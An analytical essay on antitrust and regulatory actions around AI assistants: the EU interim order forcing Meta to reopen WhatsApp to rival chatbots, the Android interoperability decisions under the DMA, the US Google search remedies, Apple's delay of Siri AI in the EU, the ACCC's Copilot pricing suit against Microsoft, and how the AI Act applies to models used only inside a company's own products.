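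The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation into Meta in December 2025 and ordered interim measures on 9 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Its theory is abuse of dominance. Meta probably dominates messaging in Europe, and it refused rivals access to a service that it had built for outsiders and previously opened to them. Ribera said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that Meta seemed to expect to use WhatsApp's reach "to benefit its own AI assistant and to foreclose rivals". Foreclosure is also Whinston's concern, although the legal case rests on refusing access rather than on tying.

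Meta had tried to settle the matter in March by readmitting assistants for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. In May, Meta offered a month of free access, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. Few free assistants could survive a fee of, say, 5 cents per reply. A user who got ten replies a day would cost the assistant's maker $15 a month in fees, compared with about 10 cents for running a small model.

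*Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* (MLex) reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals don't need WhatsApp, that technical pressure on its systems justified the ban, and that the fee restored real access. The first argument has some merit for OpenAI, which has its own popular app, but much less for a start-up whose users have only used its assistant on WhatsApp. A fee that covered Meta's costs would answer the second. According to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), Meta also complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free, and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". But the order only restores the terms Meta offered before it changed them.

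Meta had five working days to comply and risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it doesn't. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or June 2029 at the latest. Meta said it would appeal. The main investigation was still open when the Commission published the full text on 20 October 2026, so the Commission has found only an apparent infringement.

The Commission had last used such an interim order in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), its newer rules for the largest platforms, also covers WhatsApp, but *Reaching tipping point*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld, suggests that the Commission relied on antitrust law instead because the case was urgent. Ribera feared that one company could come to dominate the market before an ordinary investigation ended.

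Italy's competition authority acted first. In July 2025 it opened a case, closer to a tying complaint, over Meta's decision to put Meta AI inside WhatsApp without users asking for it. It later added the new terms to the case and ordered Meta to suspend them in December 2025. Brazil's authority, CADE, issued a similar order in January 2026 after complaints from the makers of the chatbots Luzia and Zapia. Meta then told developers that they could continue to serve people with Brazilian phone numbers.

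The Commission could test Meta's claim that AI assistants don't need access to WhatsApp by finding out how many of each assistant's WhatsApp users moved to its own app after the ban. If nine in ten did, that would support Meta's claim, but if only one in ten did, the ban had cut off most of the assistant's business.

### Google's phones and its default deals

Around 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone. On 16 July 2026 the Commission told Google how to comply with the DMA's rule on *interoperability*, which requires Google to let other companies' services use the same phone features as its own. Google must open 11 features to other assistants free of charge, including on phones made by other manufacturers, and can't require an assistant to be the default before giving it access. Most of the changes are due by 1 August 2027, but Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants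 listen for their own wake words at once.

Other assistants will also get equal access to the small Gemini models that already run on many Android phones. A start-up could then summarise messages on the phone without paying a lab for tokens.

The Commission has treated an assistant's permission to act on the phone separately from its status as the default, so phone makers can still choose the default and sell that position. Google also keeps a head start of about a year, during which people may get used to Gemini doing their shopping.

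Google has argued that such rules put users' privacy and security at risk. The concern is reasonable, because a malicious assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could do a lot of damage. The decision lets Google set objective conditions for access to five sensitive features. Independent certifiers, as well as Google, will check applicants within four weeks. According to a legal analysis published by Wolters Kluwer, the final decision gives Google more control than the April draft did. How much access rivals get will depend on the conditions, and Google doesn't have to publish a draft of them until February 2027.

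A second decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with rivals from January 2027, at a price set by a formula. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) states that chatbots with a search function qualify to receive it. OpenAI or a smaller company could use the data to learn which results people found useful, without needing millions of searches of its own. Neither decision accuses Google of breaking the law or imposes a fine, and Google can challenge both in court.

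The EU has also punished an older tie, in which Google licensed its app store only to phone makers that also installed Google Search and its Chrome browser. The Commission fined Google in 2018, and the EU's highest court confirmed a fine of €4.125 billion on 2 July 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The appeals took eight years, which helps explain Ribera's impatience over WhatsApp.

#### The American search remedies

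In the United States, Judge Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple, phone makers and others to make its search engine the default. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying for default positions, but he barred exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google can't pay a phone maker on condition that it leaves out other AI assistants, or require it to distribute Gemini in order to license Google's app store. A later order limited default contracts to one year.

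The case was about search, but Mehta included Gemini to stop Google from using the same contracts to win the market for assistants. During the remedies trial, a Google executive testified that Google was paying Samsung to install Gemini on its phones. Google argued throughout that people use its products because they prefer them. Google and the government both appealed early in 2026.

The one-year limit may change little at first. Suppose the default on a phone brings Google $5 per owner a year and would bring a lab $3. Google can outbid the lab every year until the default would bring the lab more than it brings Google. The ban on exclusive deals helps the lab sooner, because the lab can pay for a place next to Gemini without outbidding Google for the default.

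### Siri in Europe

In June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that draws on Google's technology, and said it would not offer the assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU that autumn. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Commission for rejecting every solution Apple proposed. Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU, and the DMA's obligations on Apple cover iOS and iPadOS but not macOS.

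According to Quartz, Apple objected that the Commission's reading would give any rival assistant the same access as Siri has to messages, purchases, files and actions in other apps, without the safeguards Apple considers essential. Apple proposed a go-between called Trusted System Agent, which would give rivals comparable abilities, and wanted 18 months to introduce it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called this a request for an 18-month exemption. He said that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

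Both accounts can be true. Apple is allowed to launch Siri AI whenever it likes if other assistants get equal access, but it wasn't ready to provide that access at launch. Apple could fairly point out that Google got more than a year to open Android while Gemini kept working. The Commission could reply that Gemini's features were already on people's phones, and that letting Apple launch first would create the kind of head start the Commission was trying to remove from Android.

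mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) calls Apple's reason a pretext, since Apple could have left out the disputed features, and suspects that Siri AI simply wasn't finished. Aymeric (2026), in *Siri AI*, cites a Bloomberg report that iPhones in the EU would have to wait until 2027 and that Apple was knowingly using the delay to put pressure on Brussels. By mid-October the tone had softened. Schwuchow (2026), in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*, noticed a new sentence in Apple's announcements saying that it was working constructively with the EU, and in early November mobiFlip described the outlook as "optimistic".

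The delay makes it possible to test whether Siri AI takes users from ChatGPT. If it does, use of ChatGPT on iPhones should grow more slowly in countries that have Siri AI than in the EU. Comparing Android users in the same places would remove differences unrelated to Siri. The result would show how much an assistant gains from coming with the phone, but it couldn't separate the effect of being the default from that of Siri's deeper access to apps.

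### A choice inside Siri

iPhone owners with Siri AI can already use a competitor inside Apple's own app. Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, describes how this worked in the June test version. The app starts with Siri. To reach ChatGPT, the user holds down the text box, taps "Ask…" and picks it from a menu. iClarified's *Apple Has Built a Framework for Third-Party AI Models in Siri* (2026) relays a report that Apple had built a way to add Gemini and other assistants to the choice.

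Apple has published no figures on how many people switch, and low use would be hard to interpret. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 owners would prefer ChatGPT if they compared the two, but only 30 of them find the menu and switch. Apple could conclude that the other 970 were content with Siri, even though 270 of them would prefer ChatGPT.

The best evidence on such choices is again from search. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues describe an experiment with American computer users. When they made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. When they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted preferred to keep using it afterwards. When they changed the default to Bing, many people never changed it back.

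A menu behind a long press is a weaker prompt than the choice screen that led one user in a hundred to switch search engines. A choice screen may have more effect on assistant users than it did on search users, because many people have already tried ChatGPT and know whether they like it. But in the experiment, trying the alternative changed far more people's minds than being asked to choose. A better test of Siri would give a random group ChatGPT for their first two weeks with the phone, then ask everyone in the test which assistant they wanted to keep.

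The choice also matters to a lawsuit that xAI and its sister company X filed against Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court in August 2025. They alleged that Apple's agreement to put ChatGPT into the iPhone was exclusive, that it gave OpenAI users' questions that rivals needed in order to improve, and that Apple favoured ChatGPT in its app store. The claim about questions resembles Whinston's argument about scale, with data in place of sales. Apple answered that the agreement wasn't exclusive and that it had always expected to add other assistants. In autumn 2025 a judge declined to dismiss the case but did not decide who was right. If Apple opens Siri to several assistants, the claim of exclusivity will be harder to sustain for the future, though xAI can still seek damages for the past.

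### Copilot and the price of the suite

Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, has sued Microsoft over how it added Copilot to its consumer subscriptions. Microsoft raised the yearly price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million existing subscribers that they could accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel, without mentioning that they could keep the old features at the old price on a plan called Classic. Subscribers saw that plan only after they had started to cancel, according to the ACCC.

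The ACCC filed the case in October 2025 under consumer law, alleging misleading conduct, so it doesn't have to prove that Microsoft dominates office software or harmed a rival. In November, Microsoft apologised, said it should have been clearer, and offered refunds to people who moved to Classic. If all 2.7 million customers paid the increase for a year, Microsoft received between A$108 million and A$135 million from it.

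Refund take-up could also show how much customers value the AI. Once Microsoft has told everyone about Classic, those who switch value Copilot at less than the A$40 or A$50 price difference, while those who stay either want it or haven't read the email. This is better evidence than subscriber growth after the price rise, because few of those subscribers knew they had a choice.

The EU has a precedent for making a company show such a price. Slack, which makes workplace chat software, complained in 2020 that Microsoft was tying its rival service, Teams, to Office. In September 2025 the European Commission accepted Microsoft's commitment to sell versions of the suite without Teams for less. A regulator could accept even a small discount as unbundling, but rivals can compete only if the discount is large enough. If a suite costs $36 a month with an assistant and $30 without, a rival that spends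 $4 a month per user to provide its own assistant can compete. If the version without the assistant costs $35, the rival would have to sell for $1, which is below its cost.

### Models that nobody sells separately

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI for safety and other risks, applies whether or not a company charges for its model. Makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties begin when a company places a model on the market, meaning it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of business.

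The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply even when a platform company uses a model only in its own products. Recital 97, in the introduction that guides the Act's interpretation, treats a model as placed on the market when its maker builds it into a system that it offers to others. The model behind Meta AI in WhatsApp would count as placed on the EU market even if Meta had never opened an API. A company that builds its model into its own product has duties for both.

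The recital exempts a model used only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and the use does not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to tidy its internal documents would probably qualify, but one that uses it to decide which WhatsApp accounts to block would not, because the decision affects the account owners.

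It is harder to tell whether the Act covers a lab's best model if the lab keeps it for research. The Act excludes models used only for research and development before release, so experiments that lead to the next model are probably exempt. But if the same model also writes and maintains most of the code behind the lab's commercial products, a regulator could reasonably call that work essential to the service, so the Act might apply. If a lab followed its employees' proposal and offered its most powerful model only through finished products, the Act would probably cover that model too, even though customers couldn't send requests to it directly.
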